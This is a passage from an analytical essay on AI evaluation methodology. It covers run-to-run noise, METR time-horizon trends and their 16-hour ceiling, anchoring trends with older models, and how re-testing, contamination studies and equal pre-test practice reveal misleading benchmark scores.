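The number of runs needed rises quickly with the precision required. *Identical Runs, Different Results* estimates that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs and detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36. On SWE-Bench Verified, 36 runs would require 18,000 attempts per model.

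Noise can be even larger on open-ended work. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) tested agents on four tasks, including one that involved estimating redshifts. Among genuine attempts, only 46.1% of the variance in scores came from differences between the setups, and the rest came from repeating the same setup. The first figure is also the reliability of a single run, $\rho$. Averaging $k$ runs raises it to:

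$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

With six runs, the reliability would be about 84%. Random error in the old scores shrinks a link's fitted slope, on average, to the true slope multiplied by their reliability. If the true slope were 1, old scores from single runs would give a slope of about 0.46 on average, and six-run averages would give about 0.84. The slope would shrink less for a panel with larger differences in ability, because its scores would be more reliable.

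Repeated runs can't remove every source of error. According to METR, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts would mostly improve the estimates for that last group. They also wouldn't help if the new test simply suits one model better than another. If $\tau^2$ is the variance from such lasting differences and $\omega^2$ is the variance between runs, the variance around the line is roughly:

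$$\sigma^2 = \tau^2 + \frac{\omega^2}{k}$$

Once $\omega^2/k$ is small compared with $\tau^2$, evaluators gain more from adding models than from repeating runs.

### Cost and precision

METR runs each task six times, which makes about 1,000 runs per model. These could in theory finish in about a day, but with setup, restarts and checks the whole evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. The table shows what larger panels could detect if they had the same spread and noise as Costa's METR link. The first and last rows use Costa's figures, and the middle rows apply the same assumptions.

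| Shared models | Slope departure detectable with 80% power | What a 6-month doubling time would become | Approximate runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 25% | 4.8 months | 7,000 |
| 10 | 19% | 5.0 months | 10,000 |
| 15 | 15% | 5.2 months | 15,000 |
| 31 | 10% | 5.5 months | 31,000 |

The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026) gives a rough guide to the price of a run. Its 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each on average. At that price, 7,000 runs would cost about $13,000 and 31,000 runs about $57,000. Runs on METR's longest tasks would probably cost more.

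Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one full run of GAIA with a leading model can cost $2,829, before any savings from reusing stored input. It also describes a set of experiments in which the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold between agent setups. The choice of setup can therefore affect the budget more than whether the panel has 10 models or 30.

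Waiting for prices to fall won't help much either. Zhu found that from January 2025 to July 2026 the list price of a given model fell by only about 7% a year. Most of the savings came from new models that offered more capability for a similar price, and evaluators can't substitute a new model for an old one in the panel.

The most efficient way to improve a link is usually to choose models with a wider spread. With ten models spread twice as widely as Costa's seven, evaluators could detect a 10% departure in about 10,000 runs instead of 31,000. If they can't find models with enough spread, they could test 20 models with three runs per task for about the same number of runs. That would be worthwhile when lasting differences between models cause most of the scatter, although twice as many models would need METR's setup and checking work.

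## Anchoring a trend with older models

A trend in AI ability is a line through results for models released at different times, so a change of method partway through can distort its slope. The distortion is smaller when the trend covers a longer period. Suppose time horizons really double every six months, and a new test doubles every model's measured horizon. If evaluators use it only for the latest models, the trend gains one false doubling. Over one year, horizons seem to double three times instead of twice, and the doubling time falls from six months to four. Over six years, they seem to double 13 times instead of 12, and the doubling time falls only to about five and a half months. Including older results therefore reduces the error even if nobody re-tests the older models. Re-testing them removes the error completely in this example, because their measured horizons double too.

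A single trend line through six years of data averages over faster and slower periods, so its slope doesn't show whether progress has sped up. Evaluators who want to find that out still need the older points for comparison.

### Short tasks for weak models

METR's 2025 study took both precautions. Kwa and colleagues tested 13 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 170 tasks. Ninety-seven of the tasks came mostly from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours. Seven came from RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems that METR rates at eight hours each. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had no realistic chance of completing any of these 104 tasks, and when a model fails every task, researchers learn only that its ability is below the test's range.

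METR therefore wrote 66 much shorter tasks to measure GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 (the last two through close substitutes). Each task is a single step in a programmer's work and takes a person between 1 and 30 seconds. In one, the model has to pick the shell script from four file names, such as "run.sh" and "run.txt", which takes people about three seconds. METR wrote these tasks for models that were already out of date, whereas evaluators usually write new tests because the old ones have become too easy for the newest models. GPT-2's time horizon was 2 seconds.

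METR timed professionals on both the short and the long tasks, so it could use human completion time as a common scale and fit one curve to all of a model's results. Fithian calls this general approach "capability anchoring", because an outside measure gives the scale its units. However, success rates jump between the tasks that take people less than a minute and those that take longer, which suggests that a minute of human time doesn't represent quite the same difficulty in both sets.

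Over the whole period, horizons doubled every 212 days (95% confidence interval 171 to 249). METR also calculated a trend from the 2023–2025 models on the longer tasks alone, and got a doubling time of 191 days. If the two trend lines met at the start of 2023 and both extended back to early 2019, their estimates of GPT-2's horizon would differ by a factor of about 1.7. The 191-day figure doesn't use the short tasks, so the agreement is good evidence that the short tasks didn't create the long-run trend.

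Kwa and colleagues later revised the paper and added newer models such as OpenAI's o3. The changes show that a long series is much steadier than a short one.

| Models and tasks | Doubling time, March 2025 | Doubling time, revised |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025, all tasks | 212 days | 207 days |
| 2023–2025, longer tasks only | 191 days | roughly 170 days |
| 2024 models, all tasks | 104 days | 143 days |

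The long-run figure moved by about 2%, while the figure for 2024 moved by more than a third. The revised paper reports the middle result only as growth about 20% faster than the long-run rate. That works out to a doubling time of roughly 170 days. METR has little confidence in its trend for 2024 and 2025 because it rests on only six or seven models.

### Why the slope is more certain than the levels

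METR is more confident in its doubling time than in any single model's horizon. Tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for AI models. If METR happened to choose easy ones, every model's horizon would come out too long. For model $i$, the estimated horizon $\hat h_i$ is related to the true horizon $h_i$ by:

$$\log \hat h_i = \log h_i + c + e_i$$

Here $c$ is the error that all the models share and $e_i$ is the error particular to model $i$. The doubling time depends on differences between models, and $c$ drops out of those:

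$$\log \hat h_2 - \log \hat h_1 = \log h_2 - \log h_1 + (e_2 - e_1)$$

Much of the error in horizon estimates seems to be shared across models, because they tend to succeed and fail at the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73. METR accounted for this by bootstrapping over task families, tasks and runs. The resulting interval for the doubling time was about 19% either way, while the margin on a single model's horizon is often a factor of two.

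Other analyses confirm that horizon lengths can change a lot with little effect on the slope of the trend. Models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons but doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days compared with 207 for the 50% horizons. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3 but hardly changed doubling times. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long because the usual calculation ignores how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Even that error would shift forecasts by at most about a year.

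For forecasting, the trend's slope matters more than its level. Kwa and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's o1, which has a time horizon of 39 minutes. At one doubling every 218 days, models would reach a horizon of 167 hours, roughly a month of work, about 4.8 years after o1's release. That would take another 0.6 years if o1's true horizon were half as long, but another 4.8 years if the doubling time were twice as long.

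METR (2026) was more cautious in a January note, writing that shared errors make comparisons between models only "a bit" more certain and that it still makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. The trend can still be reliable, even though individual errors can hide the small differences between neighbouring models. GPT-2's horizon of 2 seconds and o3's of 110 minutes are almost 12 doublings apart, and an error of a factor of two in either would change that distance by only one doubling.

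Even with a reliable slope, the shape of the curve can remain uncertain. METR found that steady exponential growth fitted the models up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, whose growth rate keeps increasing. A year later, Moss concluded that METR's data weren't enough to distinguish between the competing growth curves. The choice of curve matters little for describing the past, but the curves diverge quickly when extended.

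### Errors that don't cancel

An error cancels out of the trend only if it affects weak and strong models equally. Errors that grow or shrink with task length can change the trend's slope, because weak models' horizons depend on short tasks and strong models' horizons depend on long ones.

GPT-2's results could contain such a mistake, because METR assumed that the model would fail every longer task and entered zeros without running it. The assumption is probably harmless. On a typical curve (with a slope $\beta$ of 1), a model with a 2-second horizon has about a 3% chance of completing a one-minute task and a 0.06% chance of completing a one-hour task, so GPT-2 would have failed almost every run. But these estimates rely on the fitted curve, and a few unexpected successes would have made GPT-2's curve shallower. The larger weakness is that GPT-2's position at the far end of the trend depends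 almost entirely on 66 very short tasks.

METR also bases its human times only on successful attempts, which excludes far more of the data for long tasks than for short ones. People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the short tasks, but in only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. Even if ErnestScribbler's correction for failed attempts raised the weakest models' horizons by 28% and the strongest models' by 47%, the trend would gain only 0.2 doublings, compared with about ten over the whole period.

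SWE-Bench Verified is a more serious case. METR applied its method to models' published scores on that benchmark, using the benchmark's own estimates of how long each problem would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. Horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 104 days on METR's own tasks over the same period. At those rates, horizons would grow 37-fold in a year on SWE-Bench Verified and 11-fold on METR's tasks.

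Kwa and colleagues suspect that the time estimates for easy problems are too low. METR's contractors needed longer than the estimates, and the gap was widest for the easiest problems. Weak models solve mainly those problems, so low estimates would make their horizons too short and later progress look too fast. To explain the whole difference, the times for easy problems would have to be about three times too low relative to those for hard ones. That is plausible, since contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers on five issues from METR's own software. The contractors presumably spent some of the extra time learning the code, which lengthens a five-minute fix proportionally far more than a four-hour one.

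The published scores may also have contributed to the error, because developers test their models under their own protocols and may have become better at elicitation. Re-testing older models under one protocol would remove that part of the error. It would not correct the mistimed problems, because every model's horizon depends on the same wrong times. But evaluators who run the same models on two sets of tasks can at least see that the trends differ and look for the reason.

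### Time Horizon 1.1

In January 2026 METR introduced a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and began calling the original set Time Horizon 1.0. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that the original tasks had mostly taken people eight hours or less, so METR needed longer ones as models improved. The current figures come from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

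| Source of tasks | March 2025 | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 66 | 66 |
| Mainly HCAST | 97 | 157 |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 5 |
| Total | 170 | 228 |

METR still publishes both series. The older one covers models from 2019 to November 2025, so readers can look up a model's horizon in each. This makes METR's results more useful for linking versions than HELM's, whose launch lists had few models in common.

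After the revision, METR estimated that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, a rate of growth about 20% faster than before. The change of tasks, rather than faster progress in the latest models, could account for the whole increase. Costa's slope of 1.206 shows a change of the same size among models with results on both versions of the tasks. However, the slope is uncertain enough that the effect of the tasks could be much smaller.

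The effect probably came mostly from the stronger models. The number of short tasks stayed the same, so the weakest models' horizons should have changed little, while the new tasks tested strong models more near their limits. In the original set, only 14 tasks took people between one and four hours, the range where the horizons of the best 2025 models fell. Adding tasks in that range makes the new estimates for those models more trustworthy. The steeper trend is therefore probably more accurate for METR's kind of task, if the added tasks are typical for their length.

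Anyone who joins the two series should be careful about where the join falls. If early models keep their 1.0 horizons and later ones have only 1.1 horizons, the switch between versions will itself bend the trend upwards at the join.

Fithian's analysis of the new data supports the overall pattern of growth. After rescaling, its estimates of the models' abilities matched METR's published horizons almost exactly ($R^2$ = 0.996). The calculation doesn't use release dates, so the growth can't be an assumption built into it. But when Fithian converted the abilities back into human time, the estimates for some models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes fell outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of the models' ability than of the human time their tasks take. The affected models date from around GPT-4's release, in the middle of the series, where they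 would be useful as anchors between the weakest and strongest models.

### The 16-hour ceiling

METR's progress report for December 2025 to February 2026 already described the expanded task set as nearly saturated. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results page, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. By August, the page had no results for newer models and listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among those without a time horizon.

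To measure a horizon of 20 hours, evaluators need many tasks of about that length, some that the model completes and some that it doesn't. METR has few such tasks. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses. Claude Opus 4.6 was still below the ceiling, but its confidence interval spanned more than three and a half doublings, which is over a year of progress at one doubling every four months.

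The ceiling also makes it harder to fit a trend. METR leaves out models with a horizon above 16 hours, and *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) follows this rule in projecting when AI models will reach horizons of a working week, month or year. The rule keeps unreliable numbers out of the fit, but among models released in 2026 it removes the high results and keeps the low ones, which makes recent progress look slower. Analysts could instead enter the excluded models as "at least 16 hours" and fit the trend with standard statistical methods for such censored results.

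Older models can't help extend a test to longer tasks, because they fail the longest ones almost every time. On a typical curve with a slope of 1, GPT-5 would complete about 5% of 40-hour tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 about 11% and Claude Opus 4.6 about 23%. Of these three, only Opus 4.6 would be much use as an anchor on a test of week-long tasks. A new set of tasks therefore has to keep plenty of shorter ones, or evaluators won't be able to compare new results with those of most models they have already measured.

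In November 2026, METR published an updated trend that goes past the old limit. Kinniment and colleagues included more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer to complete, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) gives the new doubling time as about 3.6 months, compared with roughly four months on the earlier chart.

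The new trend is about 11% steeper than the old one. January's revision had made the trend about 20% steeper, apparently through the choice of tasks alone, so the choice of tasks could also explain this smaller difference. Comparing the older models' horizons on the two sets of tasks would test this. If the gaps between those models stayed the same, the steeper trend would be due to the newer models.

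Longer tasks also bring back the problem of estimating how long tasks take. Fithian warns that difficulty may not keep rising in a straight line beyond the present range and could flatten out or climb steeply. If the estimated times for week-long tasks are too high, the newest models' horizons will be too long. Re-testing GPT-5 would do little to reveal this error, since it would fail most of those tasks whether they took 20 hours or 40.

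A reply in *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* questions whether the original measure is worth maintaining for tasks this long, since most work that takes people more than 16 hours isn't fully self-contained. It suggests replacements, such as using AI judges to estimate difficulty, and notes that many new measures would not be in human hours. Switching to such a measure would make a reference panel more important. METR's short and long tasks have so far been connected by human time, and without it, connecting old and new results would depend on models that had taken both tests.

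### Tests built around the models of their day

People who build tests usually know what current models can do, and they choose tasks with that in mind. Critics of trend charts say this can make progress appear to speed up when it hasn't.

Deliberate filtering is one way a test can exaggerate progress. Kwa and colleagues point out that HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam selected questions that the best models of the time got wrong. Suppose a model solves 60% of a large pool of questions, and the test keeps only those it fails. That model will score zero on the test. An equally good model whose results on the pool have a correlation of 0.73 with the first model's will score about 16%. If the second model came out a few months later, its score would look like rapid progress even though it is no better than the first.

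The choice of subject could also make the two measures agree. METR's paper suggests that the faster growth since 2024 could come from training that rewards models for completing long sequences of actions. When developers concentrate on such work, test builders have reason to write more tasks of that kind, because those tasks are useful and still separate the best models. METR measures its horizons mostly on software tasks, and Epoch AI adds new benchmarks to its index as they appear. Both measures could then speed up at the same time even if the rate of progress in other kinds of work stayed the same. Their agreement would be weak evidence of a general acceleration, because both had moved towards the same skills.

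METR defends its trend by saying it found similar exponential growth in other domains, although the levels differ. Horizons for mathematics are close to those for software, while those for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter. A critic replying to readers at Transformer, a publication about AI, rejects the comparison because the other benchmarks share many of METR's weaknesses: annotators guessed many of the human times, the tasks are similarly unrealistic, and the leading companies train hard for all of them.

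The critic is right that several trends with the same faults don't independently confirm each other. But shared faults don't necessarily produce acceleration. Guessed times that are wrong by a constant factor don't change the doubling time, and training aimed at benchmarks would make the trend steeper only if it intensified over time. METR also chose its tasks largely by length, without filtering out those that a particular model could solve, so the first kind of false acceleration should affect it less. Models did worse on METR's "messier" tasks, which are closer to ordinary work in features such as limited resources or a changing environment, but METR found no slower growth on them.

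When builders have used a model to filter a test's questions, a reference panel that includes models they did not use can show whether the filter model scores far lower than its results elsewhere would predict. If it does, evaluators can leave that model out of the trend.

A panel does less to prevent errors that come from the choice of subject. If every model in the panel takes the same new programming tasks, the trend will correctly show how fast models improved at programming, but evaluators may still mistake this for general progress. To check, they would have to run the panel on different kinds of work and compare the trends.

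In one task from METR's November tests, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Results for the latest models alone can't show how fast this sort of judgment is improving. Testing older models on the first task would add little while even the best models fail it completely, but their results on the second could provide the early points of a trend.

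## What re-testing shows about earlier assessments

Re-testing old models can show that their original results were misleading. A score may have been too high because the model had seen the test or its developer had tuned it to the test, or too low because of weak elicitation or broken tasks. It may also have been uninformative because the test was far too hard or too easy for the model. Re-testing one model is often not enough to determine which of these happened. If the model does worse on a new test, the old score may have been inflated, or the new test may be harder. Evaluators can learn more from the pattern of results across a whole panel of models.

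| Explanation | Typical pattern across a re-tested panel |
|---|---|
| Old scores too high | On a fresh but similar test, some models fall much further than others that had the same old score. Models older than the original test hardly fall. |
| New test harder | All models fall by similar amounts in log-odds, and the ranking holds. |
| Old scores too low (weak elicitation) | With practice or a better setup, some models improve a lot and others barely change. |
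| Old scores too low (broken tasks) | Once evaluators remove the broken tasks, all models able to do tasks of that difficulty improve together. |
| Old scores uninformative | Models that tied near zero or the maximum get different scores on an easier or harder test. |

### New images for old classifiers

By 2019, researchers had spent almost ten years improving image classifiers on the same two tests, ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-10. Many suspected they had gradually tuned their models to those particular images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets by repeating the original procedures (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). For ImageNet, they took photographs from the same website as the original and from a similar period, and paid online workers to select the ones showing the right object. They then used the new images to test models from a decade of research.

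Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Recht and colleagues split each model's drop into three parts, written here in terms of accuracy:

$$A_S - A_{S'} = (A_S - A_D) + (A_D - A_{D'}) + (A_{D'} - A_{S'})$$

$A_S$ and $A_{S'}$ are the model's accuracies on the old and new test sets. $A_D$ and $A_{D'}$ are the accuracies it would have on unlimited images chosen by the old and new methods. The first bracket is the effect of tuning to the old images, the second is the difference in difficulty, and the third is chance. With 10,000 new ImageNet images, chance could explain only about one percentage point of the accuracy gap.

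Comparing a long series of models can show whether scores dropped because of tuning or because the new test was harder, which a single model's results can't show. Later models came out of more rounds of tuning on the same images, so if tuning caused the drop, they should have lost more points than earlier ones. Instead, the ranking hardly changed, and the best models lost the fewest points.

| Test | Model | Old images | New images | Drop in points | Drop on the probit scale |
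|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random features, an early method | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10 | Best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 0.45 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet, from 2012 | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | Best model on the old images | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 0.36 |

The best models' advantage comes partly from measuring the losses in percentages. On the probit scale, which fitted the results better, the strong and weak models in the table lost similar amounts. This still suggests that the images were harder, since the later models would have lost much more if overfitting had steadily increased. Recht and colleagues couldn't rule out a tuning effect that was the same for every model.

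Another experiment showed how easily the choice of images could produce such a drop. The researchers built three ImageNet test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs. In the main set, an average of 73% of workers had picked each image as an example of its category, and models scored 11.8 points lower than on the original. In a set where the average was 85%, they scored 3.2 points lower, and in one where it was 93%, 2.1 points higher. Agreement among workers doesn't fully explain why the new images were harder, though, because the average for the original images was 71%, slightly below that of the main set.

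The older assessments were right about which classifiers were better, but their accuracy figures depended heavily on how people had selected the photographs. By one measure, the best model's drop in accuracy on ImageNet equaled about five years of progress.

### New arithmetic for language models

Five years later, researchers at the company Scale AI applied the same idea to language models and found a different pattern. GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems of the same kind, without help from AI.

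The researchers matched the new problems to GSM8K in difficulty, with similar numbers of steps and answers of similar size. People working for 15 minutes solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 new ones. Others, asked to pick out the one new problem among five, succeeded 22% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. The researchers also tested GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, two older models whose training data predated GSM8K, and found that their scores on the two tests were almost the same. This last check is limited evidence because both models were so poor at arithmetic that their scores had little room to fall.

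Some models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k. Microsoft's Phi models and most of Mistral's scored consistently lower, while the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did about equally well on both tests. Even the affected models could do more than repeat memorized answers. Phi-2, for example, lost 6% but still solved over half of the new problems.

*Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting contamination, objects that such a gap fits memorisation but could equally come from an imperfect match between the tests. It also mentions overfitting to the style of GSM8K's problems. The panel's results partly answer the objection about mismatch, because if GSM1k were simply harder, models with similar GSM8K scores should all have dropped by similar amounts, and they did not. The new problems could still have been harder in a way that affected only certain model families,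 and the human tests might not have revealed it.

Memorisation explains only some of the gap. Models that gave GSM8K's exact text a higher probability tended to have larger score drops, but the correlation was moderate (Spearman $r^2$ = 0.36). One of the models with the largest drops gave the text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models gave it a high probability, and their scores barely dropped even though their training data contained a few GSM8K problems. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may also have trained on similar problems, or used GSM8K scores to choose which version of a model to release.

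Test results can mislead when evaluators don't carefully match new problems to the originals, as a later controversy shows. The 2025 GSM-Symbolic study changed the names and numbers in 100 GSM8K problems to make 50 variants of each, and found that 25 models did consistently worse on the variants. It concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) re-tested 20 of those models, using an analysis that allowed for differences between the original problems. Only eight models performed significantly differently on the variants. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, which accounted for half of these cases.

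A drop that isn't statistically significant may still be real, especially with only 100 original problems. But one would expect a slightly harder test to lower nearly all models' scores a little, and larger numbers would make the test harder. The GSM-Symbolic results are therefore poor evidence that the models' earlier scores were inflated.

### Contamination in 2026

Older tests are more likely to have leaked, which matters when evaluators use them to connect old and new results. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) compared seven models' results on original questions and on nine paraphrases of each. It found signs of contamination in 67.9% of model-language combinations on PAWS-X, an older test, and in 45.5% on MGSM, a multilingual arithmetic test. On three newer tests, the figure was between 0% and 1.7%. But detection methods can disagree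 badly. Earlier text-matching methods had flagged all seven models on Flores, a translation test, while the paraphrase method flagged only 1.2% of combinations.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found more direct evidence in four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, and let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then reproduced other questions from the same test and their correct answers, none of which were in the prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval, and in one case it included a typo from the original.

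The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked question as wrong.

| Base model | Original average | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE fell from first to last of the four models after scores were adjusted for leaked questions. The adjusted score is too low as an estimate of ability, because a model might have solved some leaked questions anyway. ERNIE's HumanEval score, for example, fell from 100% to 3.7%, which surely understates how well it can program. The adjustment also misses any leaked questions that a model didn't reproduce word for word. The results show that ERNIE's lead can't be trusted, but not that ERNIE is the weakest model.

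An older model can serve as a control. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated an earlier study of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks. The scoring code checks some requirements that the task instructions leave out. Kimi K3.1 Pro stated these hidden requirements while working on 9 of 63 tasks, and its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so on only one. When asked to list their instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro included hidden requirements on 34 of 66 tasks and Kimi K3 on 6.

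If the hidden requirements were easy to guess, the older model should have guessed more of them. But K3.1 Pro is also the stronger model, so it may be better at guessing, and an AI judge decided what counted as a hidden requirement. In one task, the model gave the exact ranges for four singing voices, which a well-informed musician might have guessed. Exact matches on arbitrary details would be stronger evidence that a model wasn't guessing.

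The paper's other test of recent assistants had no such control. Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0% when the researchers used slightly altered versions of 89 programming tasks, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Both drops could come from familiarity with the original tasks, or the altered tasks could be harder. Testing both versions on a capable model that predates the original tasks would help separate these explanations.

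### Equal practice before the test

Developers can improve a model's score by training it on tasks similar to those in the test, without showing it any test questions. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) regard this as acceptable or at least unavoidable. But they are concerned that newer models have had more of this training than older ones, which makes comparisons between them unfair.

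They tested 56 open base models on MMLU and GSM8K and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023. To compare models that had used the same amount of computation in their main training, they fitted this equation:

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \epsilon$$

$A$ is accuracy, $C$ is training computation, $r$ is the score from guessing, and $\epsilon$ is error. Accuracy stays at the guessing level until $\log C$ reaches $c_e$, then rises with slope $\alpha$. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' advantage at equal computation. This advantage was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

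The researchers then gave every model the same extra training, on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Older models improved a great deal and newer ones only a little. The remaining difference between the two groups was small and not statistically significant.

Two further experiments support the explanation that practice caused the gap. In the first, the researchers gave the extra training to only some of the older models, and those models gained an advantage over the rest much like the one newer models had. In the second, they changed the format of the tests. Newer models had no advantage on ARC and HellaSwag when the researchers scored each possible answer by how likely the model was to write it. An advantage appeared when the models had to choose from a list of lettered options, as in MMLU, and disappeared again after equal practice.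 The advantage on MMLU also disappeared when the models no longer had to choose from a list.

The format experiment makes it unlikely that leaked questions caused the MMLU gap, since a model that had memorised the answers should have done better in either format. The older models' MMLU scores understated what they knew because the models were bad at multiple-choice tests. After the adjustment, the measured improvement since November 2023 in what models could do with a given amount of computation shrank to about a sixth of its earlier size. The best newer models could still be better than the best older ones, since developers had also increased the amount of computation.

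Extra training can teach a model new skills as well as reveal old ones. This is a bigger worry for GSM8K, where the models were trained on hundreds of thousands of mathematics problems, than for MMLU, where changing the format gave the same result without any training. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, reduced the problem by training a model on one solved example and then on the test questions without their answers, rewarding whichever answer the model gave most often. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the choice of example changed the result by less than 1 point, compared with more than 16 points for the choice of data in ordinary training.

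One study applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions of it that other researchers had trained further to improve its reasoning. Those researchers had reported that their versions scored 27 points higher on average. After all the models had the same amount of practice, the gap almost vanished. Some of the original gap may have come from differences in protocol, because the scores from before practice came from several papers. Versions that had learned from the output of the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 kept an advantage, so the method doesn't make all models equal.

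Specialised tests may underestimate models even more, because few models have been trained on anything similar. Wang and Heckel found that base models did poorly at first on a test of diagnosing patients from medical records, but were about as accurate as doctors after a little training. An evaluator who saw only the first results would have badly underestimated what someone could do with these models.

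Equal practice also makes rankings more consistent. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* noted that ordinary tests of similar skills often rank models differently, and studied the effect of equal practice on 61 models and 24 benchmarks. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models moved an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking after equal practice, and one moved 21. *Leaderboard Incentives* proved that, under certain conditions, tuning every model before the test leads to a single stable outcome in which models rank by their underlying quality. With ordinary benchmarks, developers can always gain by changing how they prepare for the test.

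The main drawback for a reference panel is that evaluators need to be able to train the older models. This is straightforward with open weights, but for closed models it depends on what the developer allows. Suitable practice material may also be expensive or unavailable.

### Reading ability from saturated tests

Scores at the bottom or top of a scale can hide large differences between models. In the practice study, every model in the Pythia family did no better than guessing on MMLU and GSM8K, so the scores did not show that the larger ones were more capable. After practice, scores rose with model size at about the same rate as in other families. At the top of the scale, a 2026 review found signs of saturation in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks.

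*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) tested whether evaluators can still learn something from a test that models have mastered. It used transcripts, the full records of how models solved each task, including their reasoning and tool use. Two models may both get the right answer while one works more skilfully.

The researchers used past models to simulate saturation. For each half-year, they took seven or eight models from the previous half-year as a reference panel and counted a task as saturated if the panel's three strongest models had all solved it. They applied item response theory to the remaining, harder tasks to measure every model's ability. They then tried to predict the abilities of 16 later models, released in late 2025 and early 2026, using only the saturated tasks that those models had solved. Since every answer was correct, the predictions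 could depend only on how the models had solved the tasks.

The best method used an AI judge to compare two models' transcripts and decide which showed more ability. These judgements are only relative, but evaluators can turn them into a scale by checking how they correspond to the known abilities of the reference models in the panel. For instance, if the judge usually rates a new model above the strongest reference model, the new model should be more capable.

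| Domain | Error if every new model equals the panel average | Error with the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.42 |
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.26 |
| All four | 1.37 | 0.26 |

The figures are average squared errors, so the judge's predictions were typically off by about half a unit of ability, compared with 1.2 units for the simple assumption. Scoring each transcript separately, or using features such as its length, worked much less well. The improvement with the judge was statistically significant in coding and cybersecurity but not in science or mathematics.

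The comparison makes the judge look somewhat better than it should, because the baseline assumes that new models equal the average of the old ones. That means assuming no progress, which is usually wrong. A forecast that extended the recent trend might have done better, and comparing the judge with it would be a fairer test of whether the transcripts improve predictions.

The method failed on a new kind of model. In early 2025, the panel consisted of models that didn't reason at length before answering, and the judges came from the same period. In mathematics, the average squared error was 0.24 for three new models of the panel's kind but 6.20 for five reasoning models, whose abilities the judges underestimated by 2.1 to 3.0 units. Removing the reasoning from the transcripts reduced the error only to 3.37. In four of ten earlier and later periods in mathematics and science, the judges did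 no better than the simple assumption.

Checking the method on the panel couldn't have revealed this failure, because all the reference models worked in the old way. A panel can calibrate a method only for models that resemble its members. When a new kind of model appears, evaluators should measure at least one model of that kind on a hard test and add it to the panel before trusting the judge's estimates for the rest.

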